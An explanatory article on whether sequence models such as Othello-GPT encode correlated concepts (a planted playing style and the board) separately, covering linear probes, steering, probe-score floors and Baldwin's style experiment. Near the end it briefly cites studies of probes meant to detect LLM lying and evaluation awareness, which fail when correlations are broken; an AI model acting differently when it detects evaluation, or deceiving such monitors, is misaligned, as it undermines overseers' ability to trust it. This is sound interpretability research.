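# Whether sequence models disentangle concepts that are correlated in their training data

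## What would it mean for a model to encode two correlated concepts separately?

A sequence model is a neural network trained to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text or the next move of a game. Large language models are the best-known examples. Such a network often learns to compute facts that its input never states. For example, a network trained only on lists of moves can learn to track where every piece stands, and sometimes also how strong the players are or which moves they favour. Researchers can read many of these facts from the numbers inside the network, and can sometimes change the network's predictions by editing those numbers.

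Many of these facts are correlated in the training data. A player who likes the top left corner tends to produce boards with a crowded top left corner, so anyone who knows the board can make a fair guess about the player. The question of disentanglement is whether the network still represents each fact separately. This matters in practice because someone who edits one property inside a model needs to know what else the edit will change. The question is also ambiguous, because "separate" has several meanings and a network can satisfy one while failing another.

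Board games are a good place to study it, since the true position is always known. Most of the work uses Othello.

### Othello, and a network that receives only moves

Black and white play on an 8 × 8 board. Four discs, two of each colour, start on the centre squares, and black moves first. A player places a disc on an empty square so that one or more enemy discs lie in an unbroken straight line (along a row, column or diagonal) between the new disc and another of the player's discs. Those enemy discs flip to the player's colour. For example, with black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4, black can open on C5, which flips the white disc on D5 because it now lies between C5 and E5. A move that flips nothing is illegal. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither side can move. The player with more discs wins.

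Because of the flipping, a square can change colour many times, and a move can recolour discs several squares away. The list of moves still fixes the board completely, but only by way of a calculation. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, write a game of this family as a starting board B₀, a rule V that gives the legal moves on any board, and an update rule U that gives the board after a move. The board after move k is then

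Bₖ = U(mₖ, Bₖ₋₁),

and the legal moves are V(Bₖ).

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network would learn to do this calculation without being told that there was a board. They trained a model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had one symbol for each of the 60 squares open to play. Given the moves so far, the network assigns each square a probability of being the next move, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next move more probable. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization cannot explain this accuracy, because when Li and colleagues left out of training every game that opens on C5, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate on ordinary games rose only to 0.02%.

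Othello-GPT is a transformer, the same type of network as today's language models, with eight layers. For each move in the list it holds a vector of 512 numbers, its activations at that point, and passes this vector from layer to layer. Each layer adds something to it:

h → h + (attention output) + (MLP output).

The attention part brings in information from earlier moves. The MLP, a small network, then works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so information stays there until a later layer cancels it, and different layers can store information in different subspaces (sets of directions within the 512-dimensional space). The model therefore has room to store two concepts separately, but it may not do so.

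### Reading and changing the activations

To find out what the vector h contains, researchers train a probe. The basic idea, in the account that Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives of the method, is to train a classifier to predict some property from a network's internal representations. A linear probe is the simplest case:

p = softmax(W h).

The matrix W holds one row of weights for each possible answer. Multiplying W by h gives each answer a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each row of W has the same length as h, so it defines a direction in activation space. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in some form, but not that the network uses it. Garg (2026) stresses in *How High Is 0.6?* that high probe accuracy may reflect only what is already evident from the input.

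Steering goes the other way. One takes a direction w, often from a probe's weights, and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the network is running:

h′ = h + α w.

The remaining layers then work with h′. If the predictions change as they would for an input that really had the property, the direction has a causal role.

Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, but the probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares. A nonlinear probe, with one extra layer, reduced the error to 1.7%. They also used this probe to edit the network's representation of the board. They adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output showed one disc flipped, and the network's predictions moved towards the legal moves of the altered board.

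A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the difficulty to the labels. The same network predicts moves for both sides, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. When they labelled squares as mine, yours or empty from that player's point of view, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for black, white or empty. Editing also became simple. Adding the probe's direction for a square to the residual stream at every layer left an average of 0.10 errors per test position, compared with 2.72 with no edit, counting both illegal moves the network predicted and legal moves it missed.

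These results are old, and they have held up. Chawla and colleagues list replications across architectures and training set-ups, and *From States to Dynamics* (November 2026) still studies the same eight-layer network. In everything below, as in these results, a concept can look absent or tangled because the researcher has labelled it in a way that does not match how the network stores it.

### How style, moves and board hang together

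Othello-GPT was trained on random games, which have no style to learn. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, introduced a style by generating games in which the moves lean towards one of the four corners. In these games, style affects the board only through the moves. The style and the current board together make some moves more likely than others, the chosen move updates the board, and the new board limits the next choice.

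The network's input contains only those moves, so it has to compute both concepts from them. The computations differ because the moves determine the board exactly, but the network can only guess the style, with more confidence as the game goes on.

A good prediction needs both, because the board settles which moves are legal and the style settles which of the legal moves is likely. If a player's choices depend only on the board and a fixed style s, the best possible prediction is

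P(next move | moves) = Σₛ P(s | moves) × P(next move | board, s).

In a toy game, each player has one of two equally common styles and four legal moves at each turn. A left-leaning player picks the leftmost move with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A right-leaning player favors the rightmost move to the same degree. Before any evidence about the style, the probability of a leftmost move is 0.4. After one leftmost move, the probability that the player is left-leaning is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875, so the probability of a leftmost move on the next turn rises to 0.625. A network that tracked the board perfectly but ignored style would keep predicting 0.4. Training therefore rewards a network for estimating style, even without style labels. Similarly, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) found that a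 network trained on human chess games tracked the pieces and also estimated the players' skill.

Style and board are strongly but not perfectly correlated. Two games can reach the same board through different orders of moves, and one order may be stronger evidence of a left-leaning player than the other. The same style can also lead to many different boards. These differences make it possible to test whether a model encodes the two concepts separately. If the correlation were perfect, one concept would never vary without the other, and researchers could not distinguish a separate encoding from a shared one without extra assumptions.

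The formula above also doesn't determine how the network should store the two components. The network has to get the final probabilities right, and many internal arrangements would do that.

### Three meanings of "separately"

There is no agreed definition of a disentangled representation, and the term is used for at least three properties. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) criticizes the usual definitions for assuming that the underlying factors are independent, which style and board are not.

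Two concepts are *readable apart* if a probe can still distinguish the values of each when the other is held fixed. For Othello, this means telling the style among positions where the board gives no clue to it. Without that condition, a style probe could score well just by detecting crowded corners. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of a chess transformer that simulates players at different skill levels, runs a test of this kind for the position. It trained probes for features of the position at one skill level, then applied them without retraining to the same positions as the network encodes them at another level. Accuracy in the first block of the network averaged 95.6%, against 96.0% for probes used at their own level. Even the worst mismatch, from the highest skill to the lowest, kept 93.2%, so the same probe works almost regardless of skill.

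Two concepts are *orthogonal* if they occupy subspaces at right angles, so that a movement within one has no component in the other. For single directions, the condition is w₁ · w₂ = 0. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement factored and contrasts it with a joint one that tracks every combination of values. Five factors with three states each need 10 dimensions if factored and 242 if joint. However, a right angle between two single directions is weaker evidence of separate encoding than it may seem. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that even random concepts are nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces. In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically lie within a few degrees of a right angle.

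Finally, two concepts are *separately changeable* if an intervention can alter one without changing the other. In Othello, an intervention that changes only the style should shift the preference among legal moves to another corner while the set of legal moves stays the same. If the intervention changes only the board, the legal moves should fit the edited position, and the preference for the old corner should remain. Any unintended change in the other concept is called spillover.

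It's tempting to treat these as three measurements of one thing. A two-number example shows why they aren't. Let s be the strength of a left-leaning style and b the state of some square, and suppose that the network stores them as

h = (s + b, b).

Raising s by one adds (1, 0) to h, and raising b by one adds (1, 1). These directions meet at 45 degrees, so the concepts are not orthogonal. Both can still be read exactly, because b is the second number and s is the first minus the second. They can also be changed separately, since adding (1, 0) raises s without changing b. But the probe for s has the weights (1, −1), and steering with a probe's weights, as Nanda and colleagues did for the board, has a different effect here. Adding (1, −1) raises s by two and lowers b by one. The activations are the same in both cases, so the spillover into b comes from the choice of steering vector.

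Orthogonality doesn't guarantee that steering one concept leaves the other unchanged, either. If a model stores the two concepts at right angles, as h = (s, b), but the next layer adds a little of s to b because the two go together in the training games, then steering s also changes b one layer later. More generally, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, the effect of a steering vector depends on the state it is added to and on the computation that follows.

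Trained language models show similar gaps. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a few active features out of many, on sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most features tracked a single concept. Steering two features at once changed the outcome by almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features did not interfere with each other. Yet steering a single feature often changed several concepts. For one common type of autoencoder on a small language model, the intended change averaged about 0.3 times the sum of the unintended ones; the best type reached 0.84. This is close to a case of concepts that are orthogonal but can't be changed separately, though not strictly one, because the interference test measures the effects of steering rather than angles.

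In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) wrote documents that switch between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. They looked in ten language models for two "timers", the number of sentences since each kind of switch. The planes that carry the timers were clearly not orthogonal, since the smaller angle between them averaged 54 degrees, against 80 for unrelated planes. But removing the language plane destroyed 84% of the readable signal about the language timer, while removing the topic plane destroyed only 1.6% of it. When the timers were steered to new values, probes read the intended value in 94% of cases. However, the only shift tested for its effect on the models' predictions, in the language timer, had no consistent effect on the text that followed beyond that of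 an equally large shift in the topic timer.

Anyone who claims that a concept can be changed separately therefore has to specify whether the change appears in a probe's output or in the network's predictions. The two timers were also independent by design, which makes them an easier case than a player's style and the board, which are linked in every game the network trains on.

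## What happened when a playing style was planted in Othello games?

Baldwin ran the experiment in 2023, on a research fellowship with XLab at the University of Chicago, and posted the write-up in 2024. The work was early for this field, as linear probes for the Othello board were only a few months old and the sparse-autoencoder studies of Othello networks that *From States to Dynamics* cites all date from 2024 or later. The design still suits the question unusually well because Baldwin chose the style, controlled how strongly it shaped the games, and knew its true value in every game.

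Baldwin trained two networks with the same architecture as Othello-GPT, plus one extra symbol for a pass. The training data was 5 million games of random legal moves for the first network and 5 million games with a planted style for the second. Estimating a style would not have helped the first network predict moves, so it can serve as a baseline for the second.

### The style is a ranking of squares

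For each styled game, the generator draws one of four player types, one for each corner of the board. At every turn it plays the type's preferred move with probability 0.8. Otherwise it picks at random from all the legal moves, including the preferred one. Baldwin describes one type per game, so black and white apparently share it, and discs of both colours cluster in the same part of the board.

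The preferred move is supposed to be the one closest to the corner. Ordinary distance would produce ties, so each type instead has a complete ranking of the squares, which starts at its corner and finishes each row before moving to the next. In Baldwin's notation, letters are rows, from A at the top, and numbers are columns, from 1 at the left. The top-left ranking therefore runs from A1 to A8 before it reaches B1, so A8, at the far end of the top row, ranks above B1, which touches the favoured corner. The top-left player chooses the highest row with a legal move, then the leftmost legal move in that row.

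This makes some types much more alike than others. Top-left and top-right players both prefer the highest row with a legal move and differ only in whether they favour the left or right of it, so they prefer the same move whenever that row has just one. Top-left and bottom-right players share a preferred move only when there is a single legal move on the board. This matters for the steering results below, because turning a top-left player into a top-right one changes its behaviour less than turning it into a bottom-right one.

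The ranking also links the style to the state of the board. A top-left game fills the upper rows early. The crowding of the preferred corner can't align quite perfectly with the type, although Baldwin says it does, because a fifth of the turns are random, there is often no legal move near the corner, and nearly every square is full towards the end of a game whatever the style. The list of moves still shows which squares filled up first, so late in the game it contains evidence about the style that is mostly no longer visible on the board.

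### How fast the moves reveal the type

Suppose there are n legal moves. The preferred one has probability 0.8 + 0.2/n, and each of the others has probability 0.2/n. When the player makes a move that one type prefers and another doesn't, the odds shift towards the first type by a factor of

(0.8 + 0.2/n) / (0.2/n) = 4n + 1.

With four legal moves, the two probabilities are 0.85 and 0.05, a ratio of 17 to 1. With ten legal moves, the ratio is 41 to 1. A single move can therefore be strong evidence, but only for distinguishing types that have different probabilities of playing it.

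The start of a game shows both effects. On the starting board described earlier, with black on D4 and E5, black can open on C5, D6, E3 or F4. These moves lie in four different rows. Both top types prefer C5 and both bottom types prefer F4, so the opening can separate top from bottom but never left from right. Suppose that black plays C5. White can then reply on C4, C6 or E6. Now the two top types disagree, since top left prefers C4 and top right prefers C6, and with three legal moves the ratio between them is 13 to 1. If white plays C4, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

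| Player type | Before the game | After C5 | After C5 and C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 25% | 47% | 92% |
| Top right | 25% | 47% | 7% |
| Bottom left | 25% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Bottom right | 25% | 3% | 0.4% |

In some games, two moves are enough to identify the corner with near certainty. Across all possible openings and replies, the best possible guess is right 45% of the time after one move and 83% of the time after two. A few more moves settle nearly all of the remaining cases.

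The trained network was similarly quick. Baldwin shows its predictions for the first three moves of a top-left game, and they already lean consistently towards the top left. This is one game, but the predictions are what we should expect if the network has learned to use the evidence.

### What the network learned

On new styled games, the style-trained network's output was a legal move 99.8% of the time, the same rate its twin reached on random games. When the style-trained network was tested on random games, its rate fell to 98.6%. This is the better test of whether it has learned the rules, because random games soon reach positions that styled games rarely visit. With four legal moves, a styled player departs from its preferred move only 15% of the time, while a random player departs from it 75% of the time. Errors were seven times as common on random games, but a network that had only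 memorized how players who favor corners play would have made far more.

*From States to Dynamics* describes a worse outcome for an Othello network trained on real championship games, where the moves also follow strong habits. When researchers replaced even a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones, it went on to produce mostly invalid games.

Baldwin then trained linear probes on the style-trained network. Board probes again reached high accuracy, and edits to single squares still worked. To identify the player type, Baldwin trained a probe at each layer to choose among the four corners, and accuracy peaked at 99% in the middle layers. If that score averages over every position in a game, it is about the maximum possible, because the uncertainty after the first two moves alone limits the average over a 60-move game to 98.8%.

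The same kind of probe peaked at 93% on the twin network, which was trained only on random games. Most of the 99% can therefore be reached with a network that had no reason to estimate style, presumably because its activations describe the board and the style can be inferred from the board. Baldwin calls the remaining gap only suggestive of a direct representation of player type.

Baldwin also ran the player-type probes on unbiased games, which have no true type. The probes' outputs were ambiguous and varied during the game. This would happen if the network revised its estimate of the style after each move, but also if the probes only detected whichever corner was crowded.

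### Changing the player type

The generator determines the correct probability of each move, so the effect of a successful style edit can be specified exactly. With four legal moves, the old favourite's probability should fall from 0.85 to 0.05, the new favourite's should rise from 0.05 to 0.85, and the other two legal moves should stay at 0.05. Illegal moves should stay near zero.

Baldwin tried to switch the network's preference to another corner by adding the probe's direction for that corner to the residual stream, and partly succeeded. In the main example, the game has a top-left style and the edit pushes towards the top right. After the edit, the network's first choice was the legal move that a top-right player would prefer. However, the old top-left favourite remained more probable than the other legal moves, when it should have dropped to their level. More generally, Baldwin reports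 that tuning the size of the edit could change the most preferred move but never fully removed the old preference. No setting completely reversed the preference from top left to bottom right.

The leftover preference could mean that the edit only partly changed the network's estimate of the player's style. Suppose that the edited network gave 70% weight to the top-right type and 30% to the top-left type. With four legal moves, including a different favourite for each type, its predictions would be 0.61 for the new favourite, 0.29 for the old one and 0.05 for each of the others. Baldwin's example has the same ordering. But the edit could also have produced that ordering by raising the predictions for some squares on the right without changing the estimate of style, and one example can't distinguish these explanations.

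The change that partly worked, from top left to top right, was the easiest of the three. Top left and top right share their ranking of rows, so this edit only had to reverse the order within a row. The change to bottom right, which Baldwin couldn't complete, has to reverse the rows as well. An attempted change from top left to bottom left also has to reverse the rows, and in the example shown it ended with the network's ordinary output. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

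Baldwin increased the coefficient on the steering vector, but this didn't help. The network gave all moves similar probabilities, whether they were legal or not. The larger edit had removed the board's effect on the predictions along with the old preference.

Adding the vector at only one layer had no lasting effect on the outputs, so the best attempts added it at several layers in turn. Board edits were easier. In the network trained on random games, Baldwin changed the colour of two discs with a single edit at layer 4, and the predictions matched the altered board almost perfectly.

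A possible reason is that editing only the vector for the latest move leaves evidence of the style in earlier moves, and attention can bring it back at the next layer. Another experiment replaced the entire activation vector with one computed from a different board. The board readout then became somewhat noisy in later layers, and Baldwin thinks this was probably because attention was still supplying information from the true game. When the replacement came too early in the network, the readout mostly went back to the true board, so the tendency to revert is not limited to style.

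The evidence on style edits consists entirely of examples like these. Baldwin doesn't report, averaged over many games, how far the preferences moved or how much probability went to illegal moves. Such scores were feasible, since Nanda and colleagues evaluated their board edits on 1,000 test cases and Baldwin scored the full-board replacements over roughly 28,000 pairings of positions. Baldwin acknowledges in the write-up that many of the conclusions rest on observation, and calls for stricter measures of how well an intervention works. Without such measures, readers can't tell whether the top-right example is typical or one of the better ones.

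### The board changes when the style does

To see what a style edit does inside the network, Baldwin applied the board probes at each layer while steering a top-left game towards the bottom left. The edit was meant to change the style and leave the board alone, but in this example the board readout became much less accurate as soon as the steering vector was added. Over the following layers the readout gradually returned to the true board, and the network ended with its standard predictions, so the edit did not change the style of play in the output.

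Baldwin concludes from this that "either the model or the probe has not fully disentangled" player type from the board. The network may store the two together, or the probe's direction for style may include some of the board. Baldwin considers entanglement reasonable because the two go together so consistently in the training games, and suggests that the recovery may explain why editing style only in the early layers had no visible effect on the predictions.

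Recovery of this kind also occurs in language models. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a steering vector into the residual stream and followed it through the later layers. The activations became increasingly similar to those of an undisturbed run, and the component along the injected direction shrank exponentially. The paper attributes this to the network actively damping the perturbation. If networks do this to injected vectors in general, the recovery in Othello isn't evidence of a special link between style and board. The initial disturbance is more informative because it appears before the later layers can act on it.

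Even that part lacks a necessary comparison, because Baldwin reports no edit with a random direction of the same length. A board probe reads many directions at once. It compares three possible states on each of 64 squares, which takes up to 128 independent directions out of the 512 available. A random vector would on average have about a quarter of its squared length in a subspace of that size, so any sufficiently large edit should disturb the readout somewhat. The published examples can't show whether the style vector disturbs it more than a random one would. They also can't show whether the collapse at high doses is specific to the style vector, since a large enough push in almost any direction might make the predictions incoherent.

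Current steering studies use more careful controls. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), a study of language models, compared its steering vectors with three kinds of control: one with the same length as the real vector, one extracted by the same procedure but with shuffled labels, and one that disrupted the output on unrelated prompts to the same degree. Across 109 settings, the real vectors shifted behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 on the study's scale, while all three controls stayed near zero. This comparison covers only the intended effect, and for Othello it would also have to cover the unintended effect on the board.

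Also, no single example shows both a style edit that changed the predictions and its effect on the board readout. In the top-right example, the edit changed the predictions, but Baldwin doesn't show the readout. In the bottom-left example, the readout is shown, but the predictions didn't change. An edit that does change the predictions might disturb the board more than this one did, or less.

### Changing the player to move, and changing one square

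Two other edits in the same write-up make the disturbance easier to judge. One changes whose turn it is. The network can't tell who plays next just by counting moves, because a player without a legal move has to pass. Baldwin trained a probe to read which colour plays next from the network trained on random games. The probe was more than 99% accurate, and its directions for black and white were almost exactly opposite.

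Adding the "black to play" direction after layer 1, in a position where white was to move, gave nearly the right set of moves for black, but two wrong moves received as much probability as the right ones. The board readout helps explain these errors. It didn't change when the direction was added, but over the middle layers the network built up a mostly, though not perfectly, reversed version of the board it would otherwise have computed.

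Some reversal is correct because the network labels discs as mine or yours, so a change of turn has to swap the labels on every occupied square. The turn edit affects the board through the network's own computation, and the effect is mostly correct. The network could rebuild most of the board even when the turn edit came as late as layer 3. The style edit, by contrast, changed the readout at once, though it should not have affected the board.

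Baldwin also gives aggregate scores for turn edits. Edits at layer 1 failed in the first several moves of a game but worked consistently after that. The error with no edit was roughly 0.7. Doubling the length of the vector gave the lowest average error at layer 1, and later layers needed larger multiples of the vector. This evidence is much stronger than any for the style edits, but it comes from the other network, which was trained without styled games, so comparing turn edits with style edits also means comparing two networks.

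The remaining comparison does use the style-trained network. In a top-left game, Baldwin turned the disc on C2 from black to white and compared the predictions before and after. The network kept its top-left preference. The preferred move still had the highest probability, with the other legal moves in a group below it and the illegal moves far lower. In the examples shown, changing the style had a large immediate effect on the board readout, but changing the board this way had no visible effect on the style.

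The two edits are very unequal in size, however. One disc out of many is almost no evidence about the player's type, so turning C2 white should hardly change the network's estimate of the style, even if the network worked out the style entirely from the board and had no separate encoding of it. The disc's colour may matter especially little here, because black and white apparently share the preference, and top-left games differ from others mainly in which squares have discs on them. The style vector, by contrast, was strong enough to disturb the readout across much of the board.

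A fairer comparison would replace the whole board in the style-trained network, changing a position typical of a top-left game to one typical of a bottom-right game, and then check which corner the predictions favour. Baldwin had a method for replacing the full board, which worked best after layers 4 and 5, but reports using it only on the network trained on random games.

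## Does an accurate probe show that style is encoded apart from the board?

Much of the 99% accuracy of Baldwin's player-type probe could come from the board alone, because style and board are correlated. For two yes-or-no concepts, the size of this effect is easy to calculate. Write each concept as +1 or −1, with both values equally common. The correlation ρ is then the probability that the concepts agree minus the probability that they differ. The two probabilities add up to 1, so

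P(agree) = (1 + ρ)/2.

When two concepts are correlated at ρ = 0.8, a probe for one of them can be 90% accurate by perfectly detecting the other, even if the network doesn't encode the first concept at all.

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) trained text classifiers on examples in which a second concept never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to represent it. They then trained probes to find that concept. When it was uncorrelated with the classifier's task in the probes' data, the probes were right about half the time, as expected for a concept the classifiers had no reason to represent. The probes' accuracy rose as the correlation increased.

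Ordinary data can be nearly as misleading. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on a standard image network. For example, they trained one to detect horses, collected the pictures it wrongly labeled as containing horses, and used those as the positive examples for a new probe. Across 148 concepts, the new probes averaged 74% accuracy even though they were trained without any examples of the concept, compared with 81% for normal probes and 50% for guessing.

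### A floor and a ceiling for the score

Garg proposes to read every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score that a classifier can reach from a restricted set of inputs, which the researcher declares in advance. The ceiling is the best score that the network's full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (score − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

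A probe with U = 0 scores no better than the simple inputs, and one with U = 1 scores as well as any probe could. The score is accuracy for categories and R², the share of the variance the probe explains, for numerical targets.

There is no headroom when the target doesn't depend on anything hidden that the network has to infer, which raises the floor to the ceiling, or when the input doesn't reveal the hidden quantity, which lowers the ceiling to the floor. In either case, even a high probe score doesn't show whether the network inferred anything hidden.

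Garg demonstrates this with small transformers that combine the results of several scientific studies. To weight the studies correctly, a network has to infer how much their true effects differ. A probe for the total weight reached an R² of 0.64 on data like the training data, but only 0.40 on noisier studies. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered a similar share of the range between floor and ceiling in both cases, 0.78 on data like the training data and 0.82 on the noisier studies, so the lower R² doesn't indicate a worse representation.

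The same reasoning applies to the opening of a styled Othello game. After one or two moves, the board shows which moves the players made and in what order, so it contains as much evidence about the style as the list of moves does. Floor and ceiling are both 45% after one move and 83% after two, so a probe that matched these values would not be evidence that style is encoded separately from the board. A gap between floor and ceiling appears only later, once different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and an average over the whole game hides this change.

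### Two published results against their floors

For Othello-GPT, Garg computed accuracy floors from summaries of the move list that don't simulate flips. The move number and a square's location alone predict the square's state 62% of the time. Adding who played on each square, and how long ago, raises this to 80%. This richer summary amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board.

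| Labels for each square | Probe | Floor | Score | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Black, white or empty | Nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
| Mine, yours or empty | Linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

A linear probe for black, white or empty therefore does worse than a summary that ignores flipping, so its 74% accuracy is not evidence that the network computes flips. When the labels are mine, yours or empty, the linear probe recovers nearly everything that the flips add. The nonlinear probe's result depends heavily on which summary it is compared with. It achieves 72% of the possible improvement over the simplest summary but only 45% over the richest, and a summary that roughly imitated flipping would lower the figure further.

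In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama 2 chat model. Language models generated the conversations by playing users with known attributes. The probes' accuracy ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. Accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text.

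Garg trained a classifier only on short word and letter sequences from the same conversations, and it scored between 0.92 and 0.98. All four probe scores are within the margin of error of the classifier's. Because the classifier leaves so little room for improvement, U is almost meaningless. It ranges from −0.24 for education to 0.27 for gender, on differences of a point or two. Some of the verbal clues came from the model that generated the conversations rather than from the attribute, since a text classifier trained on one model's conversations scored only 0.76 to 0.90 on the other's. Rising accuracy with depth doesn't show that the probes detect more than verbal clues, because deeper layers could make the same clues easier to read.

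Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. The steering results from Chen and colleagues are separate evidence, which a text floor doesn't weaken. They also show that accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a probe's direction steers the model. Probes trained at the end of the user's message predicted the attributes slightly less accurately than the main probes, but their directions steered the model's answers more successfully on all four attributes.

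### What the 99% for player type is worth

For Baldwin's player-type probe, the floor could be the 93% reached on the twin network trained on random games. With a ceiling of 100%, the score of 99% gives

U = (0.99 − 0.93)/(1 − 0.93) ≈ 0.86.

On this reading, a probe on the style-trained network recovers about 86% of the information about the type that a probe on a network not trained on style misses.

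The estimate of U is sensitive to small errors because the floor and ceiling are only seven points apart. Rounding in the two scores alone could put U anywhere from 77% to 93%. With the 98.8% ceiling that applies to whole-game averages, U would be about 100%. Errors in the floor matter more. A floor of 97% would reduce U to 67%, and a floor of 98.5% would reduce it to 33%.

The 93% is open to doubt because it is the score of a linear probe on the activations of another network, the twin, and nobody has established which facts about the game those activations contain. They include the board, but probably also traces of earlier moves, so a classifier given only the board might score below 93%. It might also score higher, because the linear probe can use only what the twin stores in linear form, and nothing would have led the twin to store evidence of style that way. A classifier given a direct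 summary of the moves might score higher still. Even the average row and column of the first ten moves would probably separate the four corners well.

To test whether the network has evidence of style that the board lacks, the floor has to be computed from the board alone. Baldwin doesn't report such a floor. A floor computed from the moves would not answer this question. A few moves nearly determine the type, so a good summary of them would leave almost no room for the probe to do better, as with the user attributes.

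Even if a probe on the activations beat a linear classifier on the board, the activations might contain only facts about the board. For example, the best clue to the style might be whether two particular squares have the same colour. A linear classifier given the two colours can't detect a match, because a match depends on their combination. But if a network had computed the match and stored it as a single number, a linear probe could read it directly. Computing such clues helps only the style-trained network. The rise from 93% to 99% could therefore mean that training made the style easier to read from the board, without creating a separate encoding.

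The gap also doesn't show how the network stores the style. The network could use one direction for each combination of player type and board pattern, and none for the type alone. A linear probe could still identify the type perfectly by giving equal weight to every combination that includes that type.

### Older safeguards

Early concerns about misleading probes were mostly about a different problem. A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the network. One early check was to train the same probe on a network with random weights, since any accuracy that remains can't come from what the network learned. Baldwin's twin is a stricter check, because it had learned the rules and lacked only the style.

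In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang tested how well probes could learn random labels. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict it. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorizing each word's label. On the activations of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Its high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could also learn most of the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its probing method did well on a control task, although other tests suggested that the method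 learned little by itself.

An ordinary control task, which uses random labels, can't show whether a probe detects style or only the board. A linear probe that only detected crowded corners would fail on random labels and so look trustworthy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a more useful variant. The study trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Early states worked more often, so a probe could score well by using only a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. The equivalent in Othello would be to shuffle the player types among games with the same board.

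Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, dealt with the correlated information directly. If B is the baseline information and h the activations, they compute

gain = score(B and h together) − score(B alone).

Conditional probing gives the probe the board along with h, so h has to supply only the evidence of style that the board lacks. Subtracting a baseline score from the score on h can miss that evidence. If a network discarded the board late in its computation and kept only that evidence, a probe on h might score below a classifier on the board, and subtraction would suggest that h added nothing. When Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to the language model RoBERTa, with the input word vectors as the baseline, they found that the additional information about parts of speech lasted into much deeper layers than the usual comparison had suggested.

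The method can be applied unchanged to Baldwin's network, with the true board as B, but it has two weaknesses there. With linear probes, the gain would include clues from the board, such as the matching squares, that the network had only made easier to read. The gain is also not scaled to the maximum that the data allow. In Garg's study of noisy data, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 even though the network recovered the same share of that maximum.

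### Breaking the correlation

A stronger test uses cases in which the usual correlation between the two concepts doesn't hold. Probes that score well on ordinary data often fail it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), most earlier probes for truthfulness scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When a test separated truth from compliance, all but one fell below chance, which suggests that they had been detecting compliance. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a prompt comes from an evaluation or from real use. When real-use prompts were formatted like a benchmark, the standard probe labelled more than 94% of them as evaluations.

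In both studies, retraining the probe on data without the correlation helped. This matters because a failure on the difficult cases may come from the probe rather than the network. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can rely on a correlated concept even when the network stores the two concepts in separate numbers and the number for the target concept would be enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns probes that maximize the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest example.

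For example, suppose a network stores style and crowding as h = (s, b). In half of the training games the style is faint, with s = ±0.5, and the crowding b = ±1 has the same sign. In the other half the style is obvious, with s = ±3, and the crowding has the opposite sign. A probe that uses only s gets every training game right, with a margin of 0.5. The maximum-margin probe also gets every training game right, with a margin of about 1.09, but it gives crowding 1.25 times the weight of style. It therefore gets the style wrong in a new game where the style is faint and the crowding has the opposite sign, even though the network has encoded the style perfectly.

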